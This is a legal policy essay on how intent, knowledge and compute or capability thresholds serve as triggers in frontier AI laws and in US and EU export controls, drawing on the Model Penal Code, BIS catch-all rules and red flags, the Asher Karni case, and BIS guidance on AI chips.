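# Intent and Knowledge Standards as Legal Triggers for Regulating Dangerous AI Development

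## What a legal trigger is, and the levels of intent and knowledge

A legal trigger is the fact that makes a duty or a prohibition apply. Under a speed limit, that fact is the speed of the car. In laws on artificial intelligence, the trigger determines which companies must test their models and report accidents, and which have no duties under the law.

Most recent laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rely on a compute threshold, which applies the law once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do, such as whether it can give a novice real help with a pathogen, whatever its developer intended. Older laws on dual-use goods (things with both peaceful and military uses), germs and money often have a mental-state trigger, which depends on what a person intends, knows,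 suspects or ignores. Under such a trigger, two firms can ship the same pump to the same nerve gas maker, and only the firm that knows what the buyer is making breaks the law. Since 2025, legislators have begun to put mental-state triggers into AI laws and bills too.

### Compute and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is set on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 AI chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take more than half a million of those chips.

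The European Union sets the lower threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* text of the AI Act, current to July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may contest the classification in the same notice by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The EU rule is therefore a capability threshold that uses compute as a shortcut. It became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

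California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It covers models above 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds but does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits do not start until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

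Legislators have good reasons to count training operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it afterwards. Capabilities are much harder to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that they generally can't be measured until training is over, so a capability threshold can govern a model's release but can't easily govern its training. Good benchmarks for general-purpose models are also notoriously difficult to build.

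The most common criticism of compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk poorly. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A threshold based on such an indirect measure can cover too few models or too many. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration adopted that figure in a 2023 executive order. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have crossed it by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 will be above the EU's threshold.

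It can also catch too little. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years. Technical thresholds have become outdated before. US export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, but ordinary commercial machines soon passed that speed, and officials kept raising the threshold until the measure was of little use.

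The other big complaint is that compute counts don't capture capability gained after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually uses only around 1% as much compute as pretraining, so a model trained on 10^25 operations could perform like one trained on 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 while its official count barely rises. California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in their totals. This helps when those phases use a lot of compute, but the totals still don't measure the added capability.

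These totals also exclude the computation a model uses while answering. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by working longer on each question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, listed the same problem among the known faults of compute thresholds and advised against using them alone. Maldonado adds the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost.

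Regulators can change the threshold, at least in theory, and the EU Act requires the Commission to do so when technology makes it necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments were already urging an update in April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the July text is still 10^25.

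Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They respond that compute should serve only as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look, with later tests determining the safeguards. This is a decent defense of a duty to notify or evaluate, but a much weaker defense of a law that would punish someone, because a large training run is not wrong in itself. To justify punishment, lawyers have usually looked to the person's state of mind.

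### Four mental states, and liability without one

The standard American vocabulary comes from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code has no force of its own, but many states borrowed from it when they rewrote their criminal laws. It sets out four levels of fault, from the most blameworthy down:

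- Purpose: the person has the conduct or the result as a conscious aim. Lawyers often say "intent" for this.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that a fact exists, or is practically certain that a result will follow, whether or not they want it.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

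Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary slip is not enough. Negligence is easier to prove in a civil suit for damages. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one. If a statute names no level, by default the Model Penal Code requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness.

The line between knowledge and recklessness is not sharp. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not. Courts apply a related doctrine, willful blindness, to people who deliberately avoid finding out.

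Strict liability ranks below all four levels because it requires no proof of any mental state. In some states, a shop that sells alcohol to a minor may be guilty even if the buyer looked thirty and showed a convincing fake ID. The Model Penal Code largely rejects strict liability in criminal law, limiting it to violations, which carry fines but no prison. Civil law allows it more readily. For example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage however careful it was.

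Regulatory statutes also use a standard that the Code does not list, "reason to know". A person has reason to know something when they hold facts from which a reasonable person would infer it. This resembles negligence, but it depends on the facts the person actually had. Under the RAISE Act's version, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that it has. So a law that selects its companies by compute can still use a knowledge standard for a particular duty.

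### Knowledge of what?

Each of these words needs an object, because a person always intends or knows *something*, and the choice of object can matter more than the choice of level. The Model Penal Code distinguishes three kinds of object: the person's own conduct, a circumstance surrounding it, and a result of it. Laws on dual-use goods often single out another, the use that somebody else will later make of the item.

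A hypothetical offense of "knowingly training a model that can help make a biological weapon" could be read in two ways. If "knowingly" covers only the conduct, every developer satisfies it, since nobody trains a large model by accident. If it also covers the circumstance that the model has this ability, the prosecutor needs evidence that the developer was aware of it, such as a test result. The Code defaults to the second reading, applying a stated mental state to every material element of the offense unless the statute plainly indicates otherwise. A legislature could also require knowledge that a weapon will result, or that a particular customer wants one. Each added requirement reduces the number of people the law can reach, even though the required mental state is still "knowingly".

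SB 53 contains an intent test that concerns only how much computing a developer plans to use. Its definition of "frontier developer" includes someone who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on it. A prosecutor could probably prove that intent from a budget or a chip reservation. Proving that the same company intended harm would be much harder.

### One biology model at five levels

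Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a model on DNA and protein sequences, with the aim of designing better carriers for gene therapy. After the model is released, a customer uses it to alter a virus so that existing vaccines no longer work against it, and people die.

This model is far below the EU and California compute thresholds, and it may not count as general-purpose, because the European Commission's guideline for that category is whether a model can generate language, images or video. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered this model, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

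Suppose a statute makes it a crime to cause deaths by releasing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. In each version below, the outbreak is the same but the prosecutor must prove a different state of mind.

If the statute requires purpose, the company must have wanted the deaths. For example, the founders might share the customer's cause and have built the gene therapy business as a cover. A company that sold to a known weapons maker only for money would probably escape liability, because it did not aim to cause the deaths.

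That same seller is the natural target of a knowledge standard, because it goes ahead with the sale after the customer has explained the plan and its own tests have shown that the model can carry it out. Without the customer's explanation, the case is much weaker. The company knows a circumstance, that its model could carry out such a plan, but is not practically certain of the result.

Recklessness covers that weaker case. Suppose an employee reports before launch that the model produced workable designs for evading vaccines, and managers release it unchanged to meet a deadline. The managers were aware of a substantial risk and went ahead. The two sides would argue in court over whether the risk was unjustifiable, and the defense would point to the patients gene therapy might save.

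Under a negligence standard, the company could be liable even without the employee's report. If nobody at the company ran the test, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer of such a model would have. This exposes a problem with the higher standard of recklessness, under which a company that never tests is safer than one that tests and finds something. *The role of compute thresholds* suggests that courts could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. That indicator would wrongly suggest that harm from a small specialist model like this one was less foreseeable.

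Under strict liability, what the company knew doesn't matter. It would be liable once the prosecutor showed that the model had helped cause the deaths, even if the company had hired outside testers, fixed everything they found and screened every customer.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly

The biology company had a product with a recognizable use, so a court could compare what the company said it was building with what it built. But the developer of a general-purpose model usually aims for broad ability, and one model may write software, tutor children and answer questions about viruses. SB 53 requires developers to publish the intended uses of each new frontier model they deploy. No company will list weapons as an intended use, and in nearly every case that omission will be honest.

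A law that required purpose would therefore cover almost no developers. How many a knowledge standard would cover depends on what the developer must know. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them will try to misuse the model, so a law that required only this general awareness would cover every large developer. A law that required knowledge of a particular user and a particular plan would cover hardly any, because developers typically learn of these after the fact, if at all.

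Recklessness looks more promising, but it requires a court to decide which risks are unjustifiable when the same skill helps both attackers and vaccine designers. It also requires someone to have been aware of the risk at the time. *Legal Considerations* notes that frontier models may have capabilities that developers cannot readily predict before building them, or even recognize right after. Possibly, then, no one is aware of the risk when training starts.

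## Export controls: what the exporter knows about the end use

An exporter usually knows more about how a buyer will use a product than an AI developer knows about a model it has not yet trained. The product exists, the buyer has a name and address, and the paperwork gives a destination. US export law uses this knowledge. Besides listing items that need a license for some destinations, it requires a license for unlisted goods when the exporter knows they will help make certain weapons.

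The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. Under section 736.2, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. They also depend on conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

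### The control list and the catch-all

An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by technical properties, such as the material that lines a chemical pump. The list gives a reason for controlling each item, and a country chart shows which destinations require a license for that reason. The list works much like a capability threshold, because nobody's state of mind matters at this stage. A pump with the listed lining needs a license for a controlled destination even if the buyer is a dairy.

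But a weapons program also needs plenty of equipment that isn't on any control list. During the 1980s, West German companies supplied much of the equipment for Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, which Iraq passed off as a pesticide plant. Consarc, a New Jersey manufacturer, agreed to sell Iraq high-temperature furnaces, supposedly for making artificial limbs. The furnaces could also have melted metals for nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department told the company that it did not need a license. The White House stopped the shipment in July 1990, a few weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

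That December, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. US rules already required a license for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were going to a nuclear weapons project, and the initiative extended this approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. Lawyers call such a rule a catch-all control because it can apply to anything if the exporter knows of a forbidden end use.

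The catch-all controls are now in Part 744 of the EAR. The nuclear control is section 744.2 (eCFR, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*). An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if they know, at the time of export, that it will go "directly or indirectly" into developing or making a nuclear explosive, or into certain reactor and fuel work. The rule exempts exports to listed countries. "Subject to the EAR" covers nearly everything in the United States or made there, so even ordinary items such as screws could need a license.

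An exporter who knows about the end use must apply for a license, and officials then decide whether to allow the sale. They consider factors including whether the item suits the stated use, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing, and what intelligence agencies know about the importing country's nuclear plans. A firm with doubts can therefore pass the decision to people who have much better information, an option most criminal laws don't offer.

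### What counts as knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" more broadly in section 772.1 of the EAR than people do in everyday speech. The term covers both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence".

Section 772.1 defines knowledge more broadly than the Model Penal Code does. The Code's high-probability rule applies to facts that already exist, while section 772.1 also covers a "future occurrence." This matters a lot because an exporter has to judge what a buyer will do with the goods later. Section 772.1 also lacks the Code's exception for a person who actually believes the fact does not exist.

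Suppose a pump maker receives an order from a trading company, and the sales manager thinks the trader will very likely pass the pumps on to a nerve gas plant. The manager has knowledge under the regulations, even without proof. Seeing only the slight chance that any trader might do this would not be enough. The regulations set no percentage for the cases in between.

Few sales managers will admit to such awareness, so the definition lets officials infer it from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the "high probability" standard has been in the EAR since 1996. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, has included the standard since 1988, and it helps prosecutors pursue companies that pay bribes through agents.

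Section 772.1 of the EAR treats "reason to know" as another way of saying "knowledge", so on a plain reading the phrase still requires awareness of a high probability. The Treasury Department's rules on American investment abroad, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Knowledge* (2024), make "reason to know" a separate way to have knowledge. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the EAR definition, because an exporter who missed the obvious would have a stronger defense under it than an investor would have under the Treasury's wording.

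In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge and replacing "high probability" with a lower threshold, "more likely than not". It also proposed a safe harbor that would protect exporters from liability if they dealt with warning signs properly. The current definition still has the old wording.

### Red flags and the duty to ask

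US exporters have no general duty to investigate their customers. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows a firm to rely on what a customer tells it unless the firm receives information containing a red flag, meaning an abnormal circumstance that suggests a forbidden use, user or destination. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a customer offering cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, turning down routine installation, or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination.

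A red flag obliges the firm to find out more, even though it doesn't yet count as knowledge. If the bakery's owner can prove that he or she also runs an engraving business, for example, the sale can go ahead. If the explanation doesn't hold up, BIS advises the firm to drop the sale or submit the facts in a license application. A firm that ships anyway risks having officials treat it as having known.

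BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect a firm from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty.

In a large company, one employee may know something that nobody else does. Export Law Blog raised this problem in discussing Amplifier Research, which BIS charged with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. The blog objected that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations settles when a company knows something, or whether it knows everything its employees know. BIS's guidance gives a partial answer. Officials can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so the firm needs a way to get warnings to senior staff. But the guidance carries a disclaimer that it does not change or interpret the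 EAR. The guidance matters mostly because of the definition of knowledge, since a firm that ignored a red flag has given officials evidence of conscious disregard.

The first twelve red flags on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list could apply to almost any trade. Many of the later ones are far more specific and concern chipmaking. One applies when a bridge or tunnel connects a customer's building to another building that produces advanced chips. Another requires exporters to do more than ask questions. If an exporter knows that a foreign party has an owner on certain US restricted lists, it must determine how much of the company those owners hold, or get a license if one is required. BIS has suspended this red flag, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027.

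A red-flag system for AI would need different evidence. A company that sells access to a model online may learn little about a customer beyond an email address and a payment card. But it can see what the customer asks the model to do, whereas a pump maker rarely sees what happens to a pump after delivery. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't see who uses it or what they ask it to do.

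### Notice letters

BIS can also settle what an exporter knows by informing the firm, under section 744.2, that it needs a license for a particular export or for specified items going to a particular end user. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, and if it is given by phone, a signed letter must follow within two working days. BIS can also inform all exporters at once by amending the regulations.

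Under the catch-all, an exporter needs a license once it knows of the forbidden use, but BIS can send a letter if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of that use. After receiving the letter, the exporter needs a license even if it thinks BIS is wrong. Nothing in the section requires BIS to show the exporter its evidence, which is useful when that evidence comes from secret intelligence.

A letter works only if someone in government spots the problem in time. A letter to one firm also doesn't stop a competitor from taking the order, unless BIS writes to the competitor too or changes the rule for everyone. Firms still can't wait for a letter, because under section 744.2 an exporter that already knew about the end use is not excused by the lack of one.

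A similar letter to an AI developer could name the account that worried officials and explain why. The developer could then no longer say it knew only about misuse in general.

### How the EU rules differ

The European Union's dual-use rules, Regulation 2021/821, rely more on notices from national authorities. Article 4 requires an exporter to get authorization to export an unlisted item if the national authority has told the exporter that the item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. The same applies to certain military uses, such as those in a country under an arms embargo.

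Under the EU rule, an exporter that is "aware" of such a use but has not been notified by the authority must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorization. Under the US rule, the exporter's knowledge immediately creates the license requirement. The EU rule lets officials clear a harmless case before anyone completes an application, but it relies on the exporter to report what it knows.

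Article 4 also lets each member state require authorization where the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. This is a lower standard than awareness, and states can choose whether to adopt it, so the same suspicious order may need authorization in one EU country but not in another.

Article 5 applies the same three terms to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, such as software for secretly monitoring phones. The forbidden uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Article 5 is probably the closest precedent in European export law for a rule on AI misuse, because it covers software and depends on what the customer will do to people with that software.

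Under Article 5, the exporter must notify the authority if it is aware of such a use "according to its due diligence findings". In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission interprets awareness as positive knowledge, so the possibility of misuse is not enough, but it also expects exporters to take steps to learn about the risks. As written, this standard is narrower than the American "high probability" standard. The reference to due diligence implies that the exporter has looked into the customer, but Article 5 doesn't specify what happens if it hasn't.

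*Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, points out another difficulty in applying these rules to AI. The EU regulation covers software for developing weapons but excludes software that is "generally available to the public", so it is unclear how the regulation would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone can use.

### Americans abroad, and everyone else who helps

The knowledge standards discussed so far apply to people exporting items under US jurisdiction. Section 744.6 covers "US persons", including American citizens anywhere and companies organized under US law, even when the goods have no connection to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of certain end use and end user controls* (2021) explains that Congress authorized controls on US persons' activities even when the items fall outside the export rules. BIS therefore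 changed the wording from exporting to shipping or transmitting, to make clear that the section covers foreign goods.

The eCFR's current *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids US persons to "support" certain weapons projects without a license. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the project. The word "may" means that the person does not have to know that the help will make a difference. For chemical and biological weapons, the ban applies to projects in any country.

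Read literally, this already covers some AI services. If an American company learns that a particular customer is developing a biological weapon abroad and keeps answering that customer's questions about viruses, it is performing a service that it knows may assist the project.

A more unusual clause, on chipmaking, makes a supplier's ignorance a reason to require a license. It covers US persons who supply certain foreign-made equipment or materials to chip plants in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, when a company based in one of those countries owns the plant. They need a license if they know that the plant makes chips but do *not* know whether it makes advanced ones. Most knowledge rules give people a reason not to ask questions, but here the supplier can avoid the license requirement only by finding out that the plant does not make advanced chips. Such a clause also requires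 licenses for a lot of harmless business, so it makes sense only where the suspicious category is already small.

General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation, even someone else's, has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. For example, a technician who knows that a machine reached its owner illegally may not repair it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an earlier edition, allows "no License Exceptions" to this prohibition.

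The law firm Davis Polk describes BIS guidance under which officials can also attribute knowledge to a bank that finances a transaction despite red flags. BIS has applied its definition of knowledge to AI chips as well, in a 2025 statement on model training (summarized by Hughes Hubbard, 2025) and in a rule on foreign data centers, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

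### The license duty, the fine and the crime

People often call export control a strict-liability system, which is consistent with the knowledge standards described above. An exporter's knowledge can determine whether it needs a license. If it needed one and didn't get it, BIS can fine it on a strict-liability basis.

If the pump is on no list and its maker has no idea that the buyer produces nerve gas, the catch-all does not apply, so the maker has not violated it, even under strict liability. But if a clerk misreads the list and ships a pump that is controlled for that destination, the company has exported without a required license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine it for an honest mistake. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* defines the basic violation as doing what the regulations prohibit, without mentioning a mental state. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993),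 a federal appeals court accepted strict liability for civil penalties under an earlier export statute.

Some civil violations require a mental state by definition. Evasion requires intent to evade the rules, and dealing in illegally exported goods requires knowledge of the violation.

An export crime requires willfulness, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An exporter who knows that a pump is going to a nerve gas plant but does not know that the sale is illegal has violated the catch-all and is liable for a civil penalty. Prosecutors would struggle to convict that exporter of an export crime, although other laws on chemical weapons might apply.

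A company can face a large penalty for export violations without being convicted. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million because, between September 2020 and September 2024, it shipped sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required license, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch cooperated with the government and avoided criminal prosecution.

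*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, found that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) similarly complains that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry. This is a particular problem for rules that depend on what the exporter knows, because people taking orders are unlikely to act on red flags they never learned to recognize.

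### Asher Karni and the spark gaps

The Asher Karni case shows what proof of knowledge can look like. Karni, an Israeli businessman living in Cape Town, ran an electronics trading firm, Top-Cape Technology. In June 2003 Humayun Khan, who owned a company in Islamabad, emailed him asking for triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan.

A triggered spark gap is a high-speed electrical switch. Doctors use it in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) describes the device as a cylinder on a small black box that would fit in a raincoat pocket, so nobody could learn much about its end use by looking at it.

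According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005), Karni first approached the French sales representative of the manufacturer, Perkin Elmer. The representative quoted a price but warned that the parts needed a US export license and that Karni would have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and that nobody would use them for nuclear purposes. Karni told Khan this and declined the order, but Khan persuaded him to look for another source.

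In July 2003 an anonymous informant told US agents that Karni was using a broker in New Jersey to buy 200 of the switches and send them to Pakistan through South Africa. Perkin Elmer agreed to disable the switches before they shipped. That October, agents tracked the first 66 from the United States through Cape Town and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. In December, South African police searched Karni's office and seized emails and documents, while American agents searched the broker's.

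Agents arrested Karni at Denver's airport on January 1, 2004. His lawyers argued that he hadn't known the switches could be used in nuclear weapons, according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2004). That was hard to believe, because a supplier had asked him for a written statement ruling out nuclear use. Karni pleaded guilty that September to five felonies, which also covered illegal exports of oscilloscopes (instruments that display electrical signals) and sales to India. In August 2005 a judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison, less than the 87 to 108 months the sentencing guidelines called for, because he had helped the government.

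Triggered spark gaps were on the control list and needed a license for Pakistan but not for South Africa, so this was not a pure catch-all case. The crucial fact was the destination, and prosecutors did not have to prove that Karni knew the switches would end up in a bomb. If the switches had not been listed, the government would have had to show that he knew of a nuclear use or was aware of a high probability of one. The size of the order would have helped, since a hospital needs only a few spares. But Khan's customer could still have claimed to be supplying hospitals, and Karni could have said he believed this.

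The suppliers' questions about the end use were as useful as the emails, because each one made it harder for Karni to claim ignorance. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks* reports that a New York firm sent Karni one oscilloscope but balked at an order for 36 more after he told it to keep quiet about the end user.

A grand jury indicted Khan in April 2005. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that he was probably in Pakistan, where American prosecutors could not easily reach him.

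## US rules on AI chips used to train models

Unlike a spark gap, which has only a few uses, an advanced AI chip can train many kinds of models, such as one that recommends videos or one that analyzes spy satellite photos. Its seller may learn little beyond the buyer's name. Since October 2022, BIS has required a license to send such chips to China. It has had more trouble regulating chips in other countries that Chinese companies can use over the internet. In 2025 and 2026, it moved from a broad licensing system with a compute threshold for models to a test of what the exporter knows about the finished model, and then to a test of what the exporter knows about a data center's customers.

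### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in the last week of the Biden administration. It also created the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private. Sending such weights abroad would have required a license, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best published one. The requirement did not depend on what the exporter knew or intended, so a company sending weights to a hospital chain would have needed a license on the same terms as one sending them to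 an army.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

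### The statement of May 13, 2025

BIS published three guidance documents on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is the closest of the three to a knowledge trigger for AI training. It applies the existing catch-all controls to AI training without adding to the regulations. BIS reasons that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence work in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, or in Macau.

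The statement covers three activities. The first is supplying chips to a foreign company, such as a data center operator in Malaysia, that will use them to train models for a firm headquartered in China or another of these countries. The second is changing the end use of chips that are already abroad. If the Malaysian operator bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company for training, that can count as a transfer even though the chips don't move. The third is support by US persons. An American engineer who helps the Chinese company fix a failing training run could need a license, regardless of where the engineer lives or who made the chips.

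In each case, the exporter, operator or engineer must have "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that a fact is highly probable. The sentence introducing the statement's list requires knowledge that the AI model will serve a weapons or military intelligence end use or end user. Each item on the list also requires knowledge that the training is for a company based in one of the named countries.

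An exporter can usually look up where a customer is headquartered, but it has to predict whether a model that doesn't exist yet will be put to military use. Suppose a Chinese customer trains a general chatbot, and two years later a military intelligence unit adapts it to sort intercepted messages. The exporter probably had no particular reason to expect this when it shipped the chips. If the customer publishes the model's weights, the exporter could be nearly certain that someone in the Chinese military will try the model, but the same would be true of almost every good open model from anywhere. BIS does not explain how much military use is enough to trigger the rule.

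Some lawyers' summaries leave out the fact that is harder to establish, a link to weapons or intelligence. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes the support provision as applying when a person knows that the work may assist training for parties in China, without mentioning either use at that point. The item does look that broad on its own, but its introduction makes it much narrower. A cautious company will probably follow the broad version anyway, because it cannot check what a Chinese customer will do with a model years later.

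The statement also defines training as feeding data into a model while using algorithms to improve its output. Running a finished model doesn't fit this definition, so a data center that only hosts a Chinese company's chatbot falls outside the three activities. The ordinary catch-all controls could still apply to it.

A company that goes ahead without a required license faces civil or criminal penalties. BIS may also add foreign companies to the Entity List, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs", if they act against US security or foreign policy interests, for example by training models that "could support" the forbidden uses. Foreign parties on this list generally can't receive US goods without a license. Under the statement, the license duty therefore depends on a demanding mental-state test, while the listing has no mental-state requirement. For a data center that depends on American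 chips, being listed may well be a greater threat than the penalties.

### Red flags, power supply and Huawei chips

The second document lists red flags for chip diversion, meaning the rerouting of chips to a forbidden destination. According to WilmerHale's summary, these include a buyer that received no such chips before 2022, one that gives a home address for a large order, and one whose business has no use for so many chips. A cloud provider raises a red flag if it can't or won't confirm that its customers are headquartered outside China.

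Some of these signs are weak on their own. For example, many honest AI companies did not exist before 2022. The question about a cloud provider's customers is more useful because it concerns the company doing the training, not just the one buying the chips.

BIS also recommended checking whether a data center has the infrastructure to run servers with advanced chips drawing more than 10 megawatts. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, BIS said such centers "merit additional scrutiny" because they may hold enough chips to train models for companies in countries of concern. Ten megawatts can run about 7,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with its share of the servers and cooling. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold for models with systemic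 risk but about a quarter of California's. The guidance thus treats computing capacity as a red flag that should prompt the exporter to ask more questions, while the license requirement still depends on knowledge.

The third document concerned chips from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company on the Entity List since 2019. BIS named three of its Ascend AI chips and presumed that someone had broken US export rules in designing or making them. According to CM Trade Law, a law firm's blog, BIS presumed this because there is a "high probability" that the makers used American technology, software or machinery, which brings the chips under US rules. General Prohibition Ten would then bar anyone from buying, financing or using the chips with knowledge of the violation. WilmerHale mentions one exception, for people who obtain a chip only to analyze it, for instance by taking it apart.

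### Can a published warning create knowledge?

The law firm WilmerHale argues that the three documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community" and can therefore trigger license requirements for goods that previously needed none. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, says more cautiously that the statement on training puts cloud providers on notice about customers from China, which "may allow" BIS to impute knowledge in some cases.

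The cautious reading seems right for the statement on training. A warning that a whole class of activity has the "potential" to help weapons programs does not make a seller aware that a particular model probably will. If reading the statement were enough, every sale to a data center that trains models for a Chinese company would need a license, and BIS would have created a new requirement without changing its regulations or sending a notice letter.

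Publishing the warning still makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance. Suppose a cloud customer asks for thousands of chips but refuses to name its parent company, and one of its engineers mentions a contract with a military research institute. Before May 2025, the provider might have argued that it didn't see why any of this mattered. Now an official could cite the warning to argue that the provider understood why these facts mattered and consciously disregarded them. The government therefore needs less additional evidence, but it still needs some about the specific customer.

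The Huawei guidance comes much closer to creating knowledge by itself. Hughes Hubbard called it the first "high probability" presumption warning. It applies the wording of the legal definition to named products, so a company that has read it and buys one of those chips has little basis for denying knowledge. According to Hughes Hubbard, a company already using such chips would have to stop unless its supplier confirmed that BIS had authorized them or the company obtained authorization itself. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the guidance might be breaking Chinese law, which left firms operating in both countries at legal risk whether or not they followed it.

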